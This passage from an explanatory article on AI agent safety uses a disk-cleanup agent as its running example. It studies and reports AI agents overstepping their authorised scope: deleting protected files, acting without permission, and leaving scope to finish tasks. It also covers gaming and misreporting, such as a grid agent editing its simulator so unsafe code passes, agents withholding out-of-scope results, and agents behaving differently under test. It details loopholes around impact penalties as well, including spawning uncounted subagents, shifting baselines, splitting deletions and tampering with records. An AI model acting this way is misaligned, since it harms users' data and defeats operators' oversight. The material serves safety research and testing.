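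The result doesn't depend on how the agent optimises. In one example, a recommendation system balances advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users eventually end up worse off than when the system started, whichever two of the four the objective includes.

### Holding the rest fixed, or revising the objective

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to make the agent hold constant every attribute that the objective omits. If the objective correctly values the attributes it includes, any increase in the score then also increases true utility. Impact measures are meant to approximate this ideal.

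The drawback is that the agent may have nothing left to do. If old versions must stay at 96 GB, the disk agent can't free any space. If the disk also held 20 GB of duplicates that nobody values, the agent could delete them and raise the value to 14.70. The guarantee covers the direction of the change but not its size. Somebody also still has to make the agent hold constant many things that nobody has written down.

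The second remedy is to keep revising the objective. At regular intervals, the operators look at the state and either switch the agent off or tell it which attributes to increase next. They should choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most extra utility per unit of resources:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

With 4 GB free, the sensitivity is 0.25 for free space and about 0.05 for old versions, so the operators ask for more free space. The two sensitivities become equal at 50 GB free. If the agent converts 10 GB an hour and the operators review it hourly, they can stop it at 54 GB, where the value is 14.13. If they review it weekly, the agent will have deleted all the old versions within ten hours, long before the review. The agent therefore has to change the world slowly enough for people to react.

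This also requires an agent that doesn't waste resources. An agent that destroyed 50 GB of old versions to free a kilobyte would still raise its score, and the best guaranteed policy is to switch such an agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent isn't wasteful in this way and doesn't stop people from revising the objective.

Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. In each round, the objective mentions only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds everything else constant while it trades one for the other. If utility and the resource limit have suitable shapes, this process converges to the best possible state. But the operators have to know how sensitive each attribute is, including the ones that the current objective omits. The method therefore helps people who know what they value but can't fit it all into one objective, and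 does much less for someone who never realised that the old versions mattered.

### How much a designer would have to write

Perhaps a designer could avoid all this by writing a much longer objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a fixed objective that scores only outcomes would have to contain an impractical amount of information before a very capable agent could pursue it safely. Their lower limit is

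bits needed ≥ (1/p) · [v log₂(v/ε) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − ε))]

Here v is the lowest value that counts as safe, ε is roughly the value people would get if the agent maximised an arbitrary objective, and p is the agent's average chance of bringing about whichever outcome is easiest to achieve. If p is small, the objective has to rank many alternatives correctly, because most of them will turn out to be unavailable.

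If v is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the designer needs at least 4 million bits, which is only half a megabyte. The requirement reaches a terabyte only when p is about one in two trillion. The bracket measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, which may take far fewer bits than specifying one in full. Marklund and colleagues reach astronomical totals for a coding agent by supposing that one outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the objective must cover millions or billions of outcomes.

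The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that it is bad to delete one project folder teaches the agent nothing about the next folder. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps if the outcomes in a group tend to be available or unavailable together. How much the argument matters in practice depends heavily on other kinds of generalisation, which they leave to future work.

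### Forbidding one route at a time

If the operators forbid the disk agent to block uploads, the most reward it can earn falls from 10 to 6.13. If it then discovers that it can limit each upload to one kilobyte, it can earn almost 10 again. The ban has made this discovery worth 3.87 in reward. The operators can also forbid small upload limits, but the agent may then find that it can slow the network instead.

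*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital page by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, describes this pattern. If a penalty excludes the best option, the next-best may be the most similar option that the penalty doesn't cover. In Yudkowsky's example, programmers tell an AI to make people happy and then discover that it plans to give them heroin. They penalise that, so it plans to give them cocaine instead. They penalise all forced drugging by the AI, so it plans to build a separate machine to drug people. Later it considers paying humans to do it, and then advertising heroin to volunteers. After each patch, the AI behaves well until it becomes capable enough to find another loophole.

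*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a reason to expect the replacement to resemble the forbidden behaviour. The AI was already attempting that behaviour, so the behaviour probably scored well, and close variants probably do too.

According to Arbital, the problem arises only when the system searches for whatever leads to its goal, the domain has too many alternatives for anyone to list, and the designers can't define exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because there are only eight other squares to check. In the four-action model of the disk, bans on blocking, deletion and the move leave only compression, so the patching stops there. A real server has too many settings for anyone to check every alternative this way.

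Yudkowsky concludes that designers should list what the system may do, as the disk agent's written scope does, instead of what it may not do. However, the agent then can't use a good method that nobody thought to list. One commenter agreed with the basic argument but doubted that the danger was real, because sensible researchers wouldn't build a system that maximises an explicit goal with exceptions attached. That may be right about ambitious systems, but many administrators would start with a target and a few exceptions for an agent that clears a disk.

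### Splitting a change into small pieces

Some loopholes are specific to criteria about side effects. For example, an agent limited to irreversibly deleting 10 GB an hour can still delete 240 GB a day, so the limit has to be cumulative, like the one on transfers to the other team's disk.

A cumulative cap eventually runs out, even if the agent does only harmless work. If the agent needs to delete 1 GB of expired logs an hour, a 10 GB cap lasts ten hours, and then somebody has to approve more. Resetting the total at each weekly review is less trouble, but it allows 520 GB of deletions a year, so the reviewer has to look at what the agent deleted and not just confirm that the total is under 10 GB.

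Penalties can have the same fault. Suppose a designer wants to discourage large deletions especially strongly, and so sets the penalty for each step to the square of the number of gigabytes deleted.

| How the agent deletes 80 GB | Penalty is the square | Penalty is proportional | Penalty is the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 6,400 | 80 | 8.9 |
| Eight steps of 10 GB | 800 | 80 | 25.3 |
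| Eighty steps of 1 GB | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If the penalty is the square of the amount deleted in each step, the agent can lower its total by splitting a large deletion into several smaller ones. The square root has the opposite problem, because an agent that has to delete something anyway can delete more in the same step for little added penalty. Only a proportional penalty gives the same total however the agent divides the work, but it lacks the extra protection against large deletions that the designer wanted.

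A 10 GB cap on deletions also counts 5,000 theses of 2 MB each the same as one 10 GB crash report, though losing the theses would be far worse. A second cap on the number of deleted files that have no backup would fix this, as long as the operators have a reliable list of which files are backed up. Each cap also has to cover the combined deletions of everything that acts for the agent. If each account has its own 10 GB limit, four accounts can delete 40 GB.

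### Building an agent that the measure does not count

Attainable utility preservation measures only what the agent itself could achieve, so a subagent can become more capable without adding to the penalty. LessWrong's *Impact Regularization* index lists two posts by Stuart Armstrong on this problem, both from early 2020.

In the earlier example, compressing the logs raised the value of an auxiliary goal, writing a 200 GB file, from 0.729 to 0.9, so the penalty was 0.171. Suppose the agent instead starts a second program that compresses the logs, bars the agent from writing large files until the fourth hour, and refuses to write one on the agent's behalf. The agent's own value stays at 0.729, so the penalty is zero. The second program could write the file in the second hour, at a value of 0.9, but the penalty doesn't measure what the second program can do.

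This goes further than an agent that restricts itself, because the agent is restricted but the subagent keeps the ability. With the stepwise baseline, the subagent's later deletions also incur no penalty, as with the scheduled midnight deletion.

The most direct repair is to calculate the value for the agent and all its subagents acting together. That brings the value back to 0.9 and the penalty back to 0.171. A server usually records which program started which, so this is feasible for ordinary subagents. But the agent could also edit a script that already runs under another account, or persuade the administrator to install something, and neither would appear in the record as its subagent. Counting everyone the agent has influenced would be too broad. Users with more free space can write large files sooner, so helping them would count as gaining power.

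The operators could also measure what anyone could achieve, rather than what a particular agent could. With the stepwise baseline, this penalises the creation of the subagent once, and the subagent's presence then becomes part of the baseline. The operators could instead count missing files and compare the total with what it would be if the agent had never acted. This would detect deletions by a subagent, a script or a persuaded administrator, since it doesn't matter who deleted the file. It would not detect a subagent that collects passwords and changes no files, and it would again give the agent a reason to offset the benefits of its task.

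Forbidding subagents through file and process permissions removes the need to measure them. However, the agent then has no subagents to help with large jobs, and the permissions block only programs that the operating system can recognise. This is the best of these repairs for the disk agent, which needs no help.

### Changing what the comparison depends on

An agent can also lower its penalty by changing the baseline. Suppose the operators predict uploads from the previous day's figures. If the agent slows uploads from 20 GB to 10 GB an hour for a day, the prediction falls to 10 GB an hour, and the stepwise penalty for blocking all uploads falls from 20 GB to 10 GB. The operators can base the prediction on records from before the agent started, but those records will go out of date as people's use of the server changes.

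A trusted script has a similar weakness if the agent can edit the script's settings. The agent can add the project folder to the list of things the script compresses and removes, then delete the folder without penalty because the script would have removed it anyway. Keeping the script under a separate account prevents this, but someone then has to update the script by hand. If the baseline is what the administrator would decide, permission settings can't protect it, because the agent can change that decision by giving the administrator a misleading report.

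A loophole can also come from how the criterion is measured. Suppose the agent may delete a file only if the backup index lists another copy, and the index updates at midnight. At 10:00 the agent deletes the backup, which is allowed because the original still exists. At 11:00 it deletes the original, which is allowed because the index still lists the backup, and no copy of the file remains.

Marklund and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective is to reduce power cuts while keeping the code able to pass simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce the number of cuts, then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. It meets both parts of its objective while increasing the risk of a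 catastrophic blackout.

An agent that controls how the world is described can achieve the same effect without tampering with sensors. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an advanced system can change the description, designers lose control over how detailed it is. If the disk agent merged "project files" and "temporary files" into "old files", and the measure tracked only whether each category still existed, deleting the project folder would not change the measure.

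The general fix is to keep the baseline, the measuring program and its records where the agent can't change them. For the disk, a separate server could keep an hourly list of all files. With 2 million files and 200 bytes per entry, each list takes 400 MB and a week of them takes about 67 GB, or less if the server stores only the changes, so the storage is affordable. This doesn't protect the other things the measure depends on, such as what users choose to upload, which an agent that manages their disk is bound to influence.

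### Choosing from the top of a trusted distribution

Since a hard search finds the loopholes, a designer can also limit the search. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

The designer starts with a trusted distribution P₀ over actions, for example one that gives each action the probability that a human would take it. A q-quantilizer sorts the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their trusted probabilities add up to q, and picks at random from those in proportion to P₀. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

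P(a) ≤ P₀(a)/q

If c(a) is the harm from action a, and is never negative, multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_P[c] ≤ E_P₀[c]/q

So a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. The bound holds even for harms that the designer didn't think of, provided that the trusted people rarely cause them.

Suppose that in 10,000 recorded hours, administrators compressed the logs 9,000 times, did nothing 999 times and deleted the project folder once, by mistake. As before, the task rewards are 3 for compression, 5 for deletion and 0 for doing nothing, so a maximiser deletes the folder immediately. The best tenth of these actions consists of the one deletion and 999 compressions. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore deletes the folder in one hour out of 1,000, exactly ten times as often as the administrators, and compresses the logs the rest of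 the time.

Delegation is also less of a problem for a quantilizer. An agent that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximiser, since that is an effective way to get such a result. If the administrators would start a powerful subagent once in a million hours, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most once in 100,000 hours.

The bound is only as good as the distribution. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, justifies relying on it by arguing that a teacher may forget some failures when writing the reward, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they frequently make themselves. The administrators might well leave out such a mistake. If they often forgot to check for backups, and the reward ignored backups too, the quantilizer could forget ten times as often. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. They also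 can't use a method that no administrator would ever have tried. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

### Many choices in a row

A quantilizer that acts repeatedly has a much weaker guarantee. Each choice can be up to 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so a particular sequence of n choices can be up to

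(1/q)ⁿ

times as likely. With q at 0.1, the factor after ten choices is ten billion.

The disk example can reach this limit exactly. Suppose an important file has ten copies, and in any hour there is a 10% chance that an administrator removes one as a duplicate. The chance that administrators remove all ten in ten hours is one in ten billion. If removing a copy always scores better than the alternatives, it fills the best tenth of what administrators might do, so a 0.1-quantilizer removes a copy every hour and the file is certain to be gone after ten hours.

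If the harm from each hour depends only on what the agent does in that hour, the factor stays at ten. Suppose each missing copy is a small nuisance and losing the last one is no worse than losing any other. Over ten hours, the administrators remove one copy on average and the quantilizer removes ten, so it causes ten times the nuisance. The (1/q)ⁿ bound is needed when the harm comes from a combination of choices, as it does when the last copy disappears or when the agent splits a large deletion into small ones.

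The designer can restore the factor of ten by applying the quantilizer once, to complete plans for the whole run, but this makes the search much weaker. If the agent spreads its selection evenly over ten hours, it can only restrict itself to the best 79% of choices each hour, since 0.79¹⁰ is about 0.1. Over a year of hourly choices, it can discard only about the worst 0.03% each time, so it behaves almost exactly like the administrators. It could do better by saving its selection for a few important hours, but it would need to know in advance which hours those are.

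Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows how to plan under such a guarantee. It replaces the unknown harm of a single action with an unknown penalty in the reward function of a Markov decision process. To keep any such penalty within ten times its level under the trusted policy, the agent must not visit any combination of state and action more than ten times as often as that policy does, after discounting. Kosoy notes that the approach essentially generalises repeated quantilization with independent costs. It can handle the ten copies if the state records how many are left. Administrators almost never reach the state with no copies, so the agent must almost never reach it either.

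The resulting policy needs no memory beyond the current state and, with the discounting used here, doesn't change over time. Kosoy also showed that an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the size of the model. A later post, *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018), extends this from approximate solutions to exact ones. The simple disk, with at most 1,616 situations, would be easy to solve. The method still needs a finite model of the environment and a trusted policy for every state in it, which nobody has for a whole server.

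### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Developers of language models more often use a softer version of the same idea. They reward the model for its task and subtract a penalty for moving away from a base policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes the actions it takes. If w is the weight on reward, the best policy is

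P(a) ∝ P₀(a) · exp(w · R(a))

The table applies this to the administrators' 10,000 hours, assuming that compression is really worth 3 to the users and that losing the folder is worth −100, which the written reward doesn't reflect.

| Policy | Compresses the logs | Deletes the folder | True value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators (w = 0) | 90% | 0.01% | 2.69 |
| w = 1 | 99.4% | 0.08% | 2.90 |
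| w = 3 | 95.7% | 4.3% | −1.4 |
| w = 5 | 29% | 71% | −70 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.90 |

A little optimisation improves on the administrators, but more of it is disastrous, a pattern Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They prove that, however few bits the objective contains, some objective of that size combined with some limited amount of optimisation does better than the safest uninformed behaviour, as long as some of the uninformed options are really better than others. This establishes that a good weight exists but gives the designer no way to find it, and on the disk, weights of 1 and 3 are enough to separate a useful agent from a terrible one. They suggest continual feedback as an alternative, which might sacrifice less capability, but leave its guarantees to future work.

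KL divergence is also a poor guard against rare harms. A divergence of only 1.5 bits is enough to raise a one-in-a-million action to a probability of 10%. A 0.1-quantilizer can diverge by 3.3 bits, yet it would keep the same action below one in 100,000. The chi-squared divergence,

Σ (P(a) − P₀(a))² / P₀(a)

reacts much more strongly, because it divides by the trusted probability. The same shift to 10% gives a value of about 10,000, and a limit of 10 would hold the action to roughly 0.3%. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan argued for this kind of penalty in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They apply it to how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action, so that it covers the results of a sequence of choices as well as the choices themselves.

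All these methods assume the designer knows the trusted policy. In practice, the base policy is usually a model that has learned to predict trusted behaviour, and its predictions are least certain in unfamiliar situations. Michael Cohen and colleagues argued in 2024 that this makes a KL penalty unreliable for a very capable agent.

Suppose a predictor assigns probabilities to two actions, compressing the logs and deleting the log folder. After n examples, of which k were deletions, it gives deletion a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). If administrators compressed the logs in all 9,998 examples, deletion has a probability of one in 10,000, and an agent that is certain to delete the folder incurs a penalty of 13.3 bits. In a situation with no examples, deletion has a probability of one half, and the penalty is 1 bit. If renaming the folder is enough to make the situation unfamiliar, and the predictor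 gives renaming a probability of one in 50, the agent can rename the folder and then delete it for a total penalty of 6.6 bits, even though the administrators would never have deleted it in either situation.

The agent could ask an administrator whenever the predictor has seen fewer than, say, 100 similar cases. This removes the easy route but causes more interruptions whenever the server changes. It also needs a definition of "similar" that renaming a folder can't defeat.

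## Testing whether agents stay within scope

The previous section covered loopholes that people had anticipated. To find others, a designer can run the agent on a copy of the server and check what it does. Several research groups published such tests in 2026, though for office work, coding and security testing rather than file storage.

The agents in these tests are trained language models with checkable rules placed around them. Their goals are not written in mathematics, and no proof covers how they choose their actions. The results are therefore more relevant to the rules and the tests than to proofs about formally specified agents.

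### Building the test

To score scope automatically, a program needs a record of every change the agent made and a list of the changes it was allowed to make. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) takes this approach in SABENCH, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. If W is the set of changes that the agent successfully made and A is the set of authorised changes, the violations are

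W \ A

which means everything in W that isn't in A. For each change, the record gives the tool, the action, the object, the fields that changed and whether the change reached anyone outside the organisation. A also includes a little bookkeeping, such as marking an email as read after replying to it.

Suppose the disk agent compresses an old log, removes the original after testing the copy, and then deletes someone's thesis. Its scope covers the compression and the removal, so only deleting the thesis is a violation. The program reports this violation regardless of the disk usage or what the agent claims in its closing message.

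Tests need to score task success separately from scope violations. In one SABENCH task, a user asks for a reply to a client's complaint while a support ticket about the same problem is open. Four of the 11 models tested sent the reply and also commented on the ticket, which nobody had asked them to do. They would have passed if the test had checked only for the reply. Checking only for violations isn't enough either, because an agent that does nothing would pass.

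The tasks should also vary in how hard it is to stay within scope. For the disk agent, the designer could write four versions of the same hour:

| Version | Situation | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 850 GB in use, with 100 GB of uncompressed logs | Compress the logs |
| Under pressure | The same disk, plus a message from a manager that missing the target would be a disaster | Compress the logs and change nothing else |
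| Impossible | The logs are already compressed | Miss the target and tell the administrator |
| Ambiguous | The administrator authorises deleting "the old project folder", and two folders fit | Ask which one |

The ordinary and pressured versions differ only in the manager's message, so if the agent breaks its scope more often in the pressured version, the message is probably the cause. The impossible version tests whether the agent will miss the target to stay within its scope when the two conflict.

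The scenarios need testing too, because a scenario that gives cautious and aggressive behavior the same result can't distinguish a careful agent from a careless one. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked each of its scenarios with cautious, moderate and aggressive scripts. It kept a scenario only if an agent could finish the task without breaking any rules, and if the aggressive script broke every rule that the cautious one broke and at least one more. In a disk-cleanup task, for example, the cautious script might only compress logs, while the aggressive one deletes everything more than a year old.

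### Office tasks

Each of the 11 models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* attempted each SABENCH task once, which gave 2,211 runs. The models completed 89.2% of them, and 15.2% of all runs contained at least one violation. Individual models' violation rates ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%.

More than half of the violating runs came from 45 ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding an email when two fit the description. For these tasks, A is empty, so any successful change before the agent asks a question is a violation, even if the agent guesses correctly. By this definition, models violated their scope in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs, although their instructions were to ask when a request was ambiguous. On the other 156 tasks, the rate was 8.4%.

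*Task Success Is Not Enough* also reports a violation rate of 12.8% among successful runs, but that includes every run of the ambiguous tasks, which count as successes because those tasks have no goal conditions. Among successful runs of the unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1%.

The violation rate depends on which changes count as violations. If only changes visible outside the organisation count, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%. Three people also judged 106 of the changes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached no clear majority on 28 and agreed with the program on 72 of the other 78.

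An agent can lower its violation rate by asking about everything, so the benchmark also estimates how often models asked a needless question instead of doing an unambiguous task. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest violation rate, 5.5%, but asked needless questions most often, in 17.3% of unambiguous runs. The disk's operators would want to measure both rates.

### Pressure without an attacker

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an AI agent went beyond what its user had authorised. Each task has an instruction, conditions for completion and a list of specific unauthorised actions. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop).

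Agents took at least one of the listed actions in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness, the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. Overall, it was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

| | Stayed within authorisation | Went beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 74.6% | 17.6% |
| Did not complete the task | 6.3% | 1.5% |

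Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.1% of the runs they completed and 19.7% of those they didn't. Task completion was therefore practically useless in this benchmark for judging whether an agent had stayed within scope.

Every task in the benchmark contains some pressure to overstep, so it can be used to compare kinds of pressure but not to measure how much pressure adds compared with none. In 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a permitted route with tedious extra steps, and in 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions for them to find. A designer who tested the disk agent only against attackers would miss many oversteps that happen under ordinary pressures.

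Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This doesn't establish that asking prevents violations, because agents may ask more on easier tasks, or those that ask may be more careful in general. In 214 of the 313 violating runs where the agent asked a question, the first question came after the first violation, which is too late if the violation is a deletion.

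Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to judge the runs. Its verdicts on authorisation matched a human's in 97 of 100 cases. But it checked only for the actions listed for each task, so an agent could do something else objectionable and still pass.

### What changes when nobody states the scope

Qu and colleagues studied how coding agents handle harmless requests. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a directory that contains rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of important passwords. Several agents deleted the passwords along with the rubbish. The researchers used a fixed set of rules, with no AI judge, to determine which runs counted as violations.

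In 76 paired scenarios, the researchers gave the agent the same task with and without a statement of what the user had consented to. They used Claude Code, a coding agent, with three different models:

| Model | Violations with the statement | Violations without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Stating the scope clearly seems to help and takes almost no effort. A test that always states the scope can therefore overstate how well an agent stays within it when users don't state it. The size of the effect is uncertain. In a larger set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, files and other details, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

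The software around the model mattered even more. In about 7,500 runs covering four agent programs and six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of its runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, though its figures leave out runs that timed out. The programs differ in other ways, so stopping to ask may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is a good reason to test the complete system that will run on the server and not just the model.

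Qu and colleagues had a person check 50 runs. The rules had flagged every violation the person found, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms, so the true violation rates may be somewhat lower than reported.

### Tasks that no agent can finish within scope

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 security-testing scenarios whose goal lies outside the permitted area. An agent that reports the correct answer must have left its scope, so counting correct answers gives a minimum violation rate without requiring judgement. This minimum ranged from 4.4% to 32.2% across models. An AI judge then reviewed the remaining runs, which raised the estimates to between 13% and 66%.

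Caldwell and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound for tasks that also have a permitted solution, because the agents they tested had to choose between the goal and the scope. That seems right for the disk agent in an ordinary hour. But once the logs are compressed, the disk agent faces the same choice, and a rate measured on tasks with an easy permitted solution would be too low.

The models also attempted every scenario without a scope, as a test of whether they could reach the goal at all. Two models reached it in only 12.2% of these runs, so their low minimum violation rates may reflect a lack of skill. Among more capable models, skill had no simple relationship to restraint. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the goal in 81.1% of unrestricted runs and stayed within scope in an estimated 70.0% of restricted ones, while the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 71.1% and 34.4%. Writing the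 scope as a formal document instead of a casual message made no consistent difference.

In 46 runs, an agent obtained the answer by leaving its scope but then didn't report the answer. A test that checked only the output would have counted these runs as ordinary failures.

### Where the studies agree and differ

All four studies found scope violations on tasks where the user meant no harm, and each found large differences between systems. In the three that report both task success and violations for every system, task success was also a poor predictor of whether a system stayed within scope.

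Having agents ask first was the most promising remedy the researchers examined. On 115 of the SABENCH tasks, they instructed three models to stop and ask before changing anything outside the organisation or anything the user hadn't named. Violations fell by 52% to 71%, but task completion also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Some of this loss probably occurred because nobody answered the agents' questions during the test. Even with the instruction, the models exceeded their scope in 5% to 12% of runs, so the instruction can't replace a file permission.

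The studies count different things, so averaging their headline rates would be a mistake. The table shows how each study would treat three actions the disk agent might take.

| What the agent does | *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Zhang and colleagues | Caldwell and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a colleague's private files | Not a violation | A violation if the task's list includes it | A violation if the scope forbids it | A violation if a rule covers that location |
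| Tries to delete a folder, but a file permission stops it | Not a violation | Depends on how the list describes the action | A violation if the scope forbids it | Not a violation |
| Makes a harmless change that nobody mentioned | A violation | A violation only if the list includes it | A violation only if the scope forbids it | A violation only if a rule covers it |

For the disk, it makes sense to count every successful change outside the written scope and every read of a protected file. Blocked attempts should be counted separately. The permission worked, but the operators should know that the agent tried, especially if they are thinking of relaxing the permission.

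Developers have begun to act on results like these. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI dropped the model's planned October release after internal tests in which the model tended to act beyond its authorised scope. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Such persistence is useful, but it can lead an agent to exceed its scope when it can't finish a task within it.

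### What a clean result shows

Suppose the disk agent completes 1,000 test runs without a violation. If the runs are independent and resemble those on the real server, the 95% upper bound on its chance of a violation per run, p, comes from

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.3%. For n clean runs, 3/n is a good approximation. At 0.3% per run, 8,760 hourly runs would contain about 26 violations.

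The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish these possibilities. An agent that oversteps its scope once in 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of passing the test and a 58% chance of at least one violation in the following year. To be 95% confident that the agent will average less than one violation a year, the designer needs about 26,000 runs without a violation.

Repeating the same few tasks is a poor way to reach that number. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times on each of their 24 systems. In 24.3% of the 720 task-system pairs, at least one run contained a violation. If each run had independently had a 19.2% chance of a violation, the figure would have been about 47%. Assuming the 30 tasks were typical, violations must have been concentrated in particular pairs.

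In the extreme case, each task either always causes a violation or never does. Running ten tasks 100 times each then provides no more evidence than running each once, and the upper bound on the share of tasks that cause a violation is 26%. Repeated runs are still useful for finding agents that behave well only some of the time. In this experiment, agents completed the task within scope in 75.7% of single runs, but did so in all three runs for only 63.6% of the combinations.

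The mix of situations in the test also matters. Suppose all 1,000 clean runs had logs available to compress, but on the real server no permitted action meets the target in 1% of hours, or about 88 hours a year. If the agent oversteps in a fifth of those hours, it will cause about 18 violations a year in a situation the test never covered. The designer should therefore report a separate result, with its own upper bound, for each version of the task.

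A clean result also depends on how many violations the detector catches. If the scoring program catches only 80% of them, 1,000 apparently clean runs are consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.37%, or 33 violations a year. The formula above also applies to checks on an AI judge. In the ScopeBench study, an expert reviewed 50 runs that the judge had cleared and found no violations. Up to 5.8% of the 882 runs the judge cleared, or about 50 runs, could still contain one.

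Finally, an agent may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios look like a common type of hacking competition. The resemblance could have made the models more cautious than usual or encouraged them to treat the boundaries as part of a game, and the experiment can't show which.

### From short tests to long operation

These benchmarks cover short periods of work. SABENCH stops an agent after 16 steps, and Zhang and colleagues set a five-minute limit. Even the ScopeBench runs lasted at most about an hour, whereas the disk agent works for a week between reviews.

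*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) examined how success changes with the length of a task. The study tested ten open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing. The shortest tasks would take a person up to five minutes and the longest at least two hours. Across 23,392 runs, average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

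The ranking of the models also changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air did best on the shortest tasks, with 94.9%, but came fourth on the longest, with 66.7%. An operator who chose a model by its results on five-minute tasks could easily choose the wrong one for longer work.

As tasks got longer, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in coding but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Scores run from 0 to 1 and give credit for partly finished tasks. Some document tasks that take a person 45 minutes or more need only four to eight actions from an agent, so human working time is a poor measure of how many chances the agent has to go wrong.

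Khanal and colleagues argue that success rates fall faster as tasks get longer than they would if errors were independent, because an agent that has made one mistake tends to build on it. Some of their results fit this claim. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task is like four short ones, it should have succeeded on 33% of long tasks, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. By the same calculation, DeepSeek V3 should have succeeded on 74%, but it reached 84.8%. The average across all ten models was also higher than predicted. The evidence therefore supports the claim that agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but not a general formula for predicting long-task results from short-task ones.

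It also concerns task success rather than scope. An agent that loses track of a long task might stop changing anything or might start changing the wrong files. None of these studies measured scope violations over days of continuous work, so the disk's operators can't use them to predict the violation rate in the hundredth hour from a 1% rate in the first.

Khanal and colleagues gave ten models a notepad for recording what they had learned, and it didn't improve any model's score on long tasks. An agent's own notes may therefore not be reliable, so if the disk agent has a weekly cap on deletions, the monitor should keep the running total.

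The most direct way to test an agent that runs for a week is to simulate whole weeks. The agent would face the results of its own earlier actions, such as having no logs left to compress in the second hour, and a single violation would fail the week. If 1,000 independent weeks pass without a violation, the upper bound is again 0.3%, but now per week, so the chance of any violation in a year is at most about 16%. This takes 168,000 hourly runs. Khanal and colleagues estimate their costs at about half a cent per run, which would put the test at around $840, though stronger models can cost far more.

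The simulated weeks also have to include events that are rare on the real server, such as a failed backup or a rush of uploads before a deadline. Replaying old upload records would capture some of these events, but not how users would have responded to the agent, for instance by uploading more once they noticed the disk always had space.
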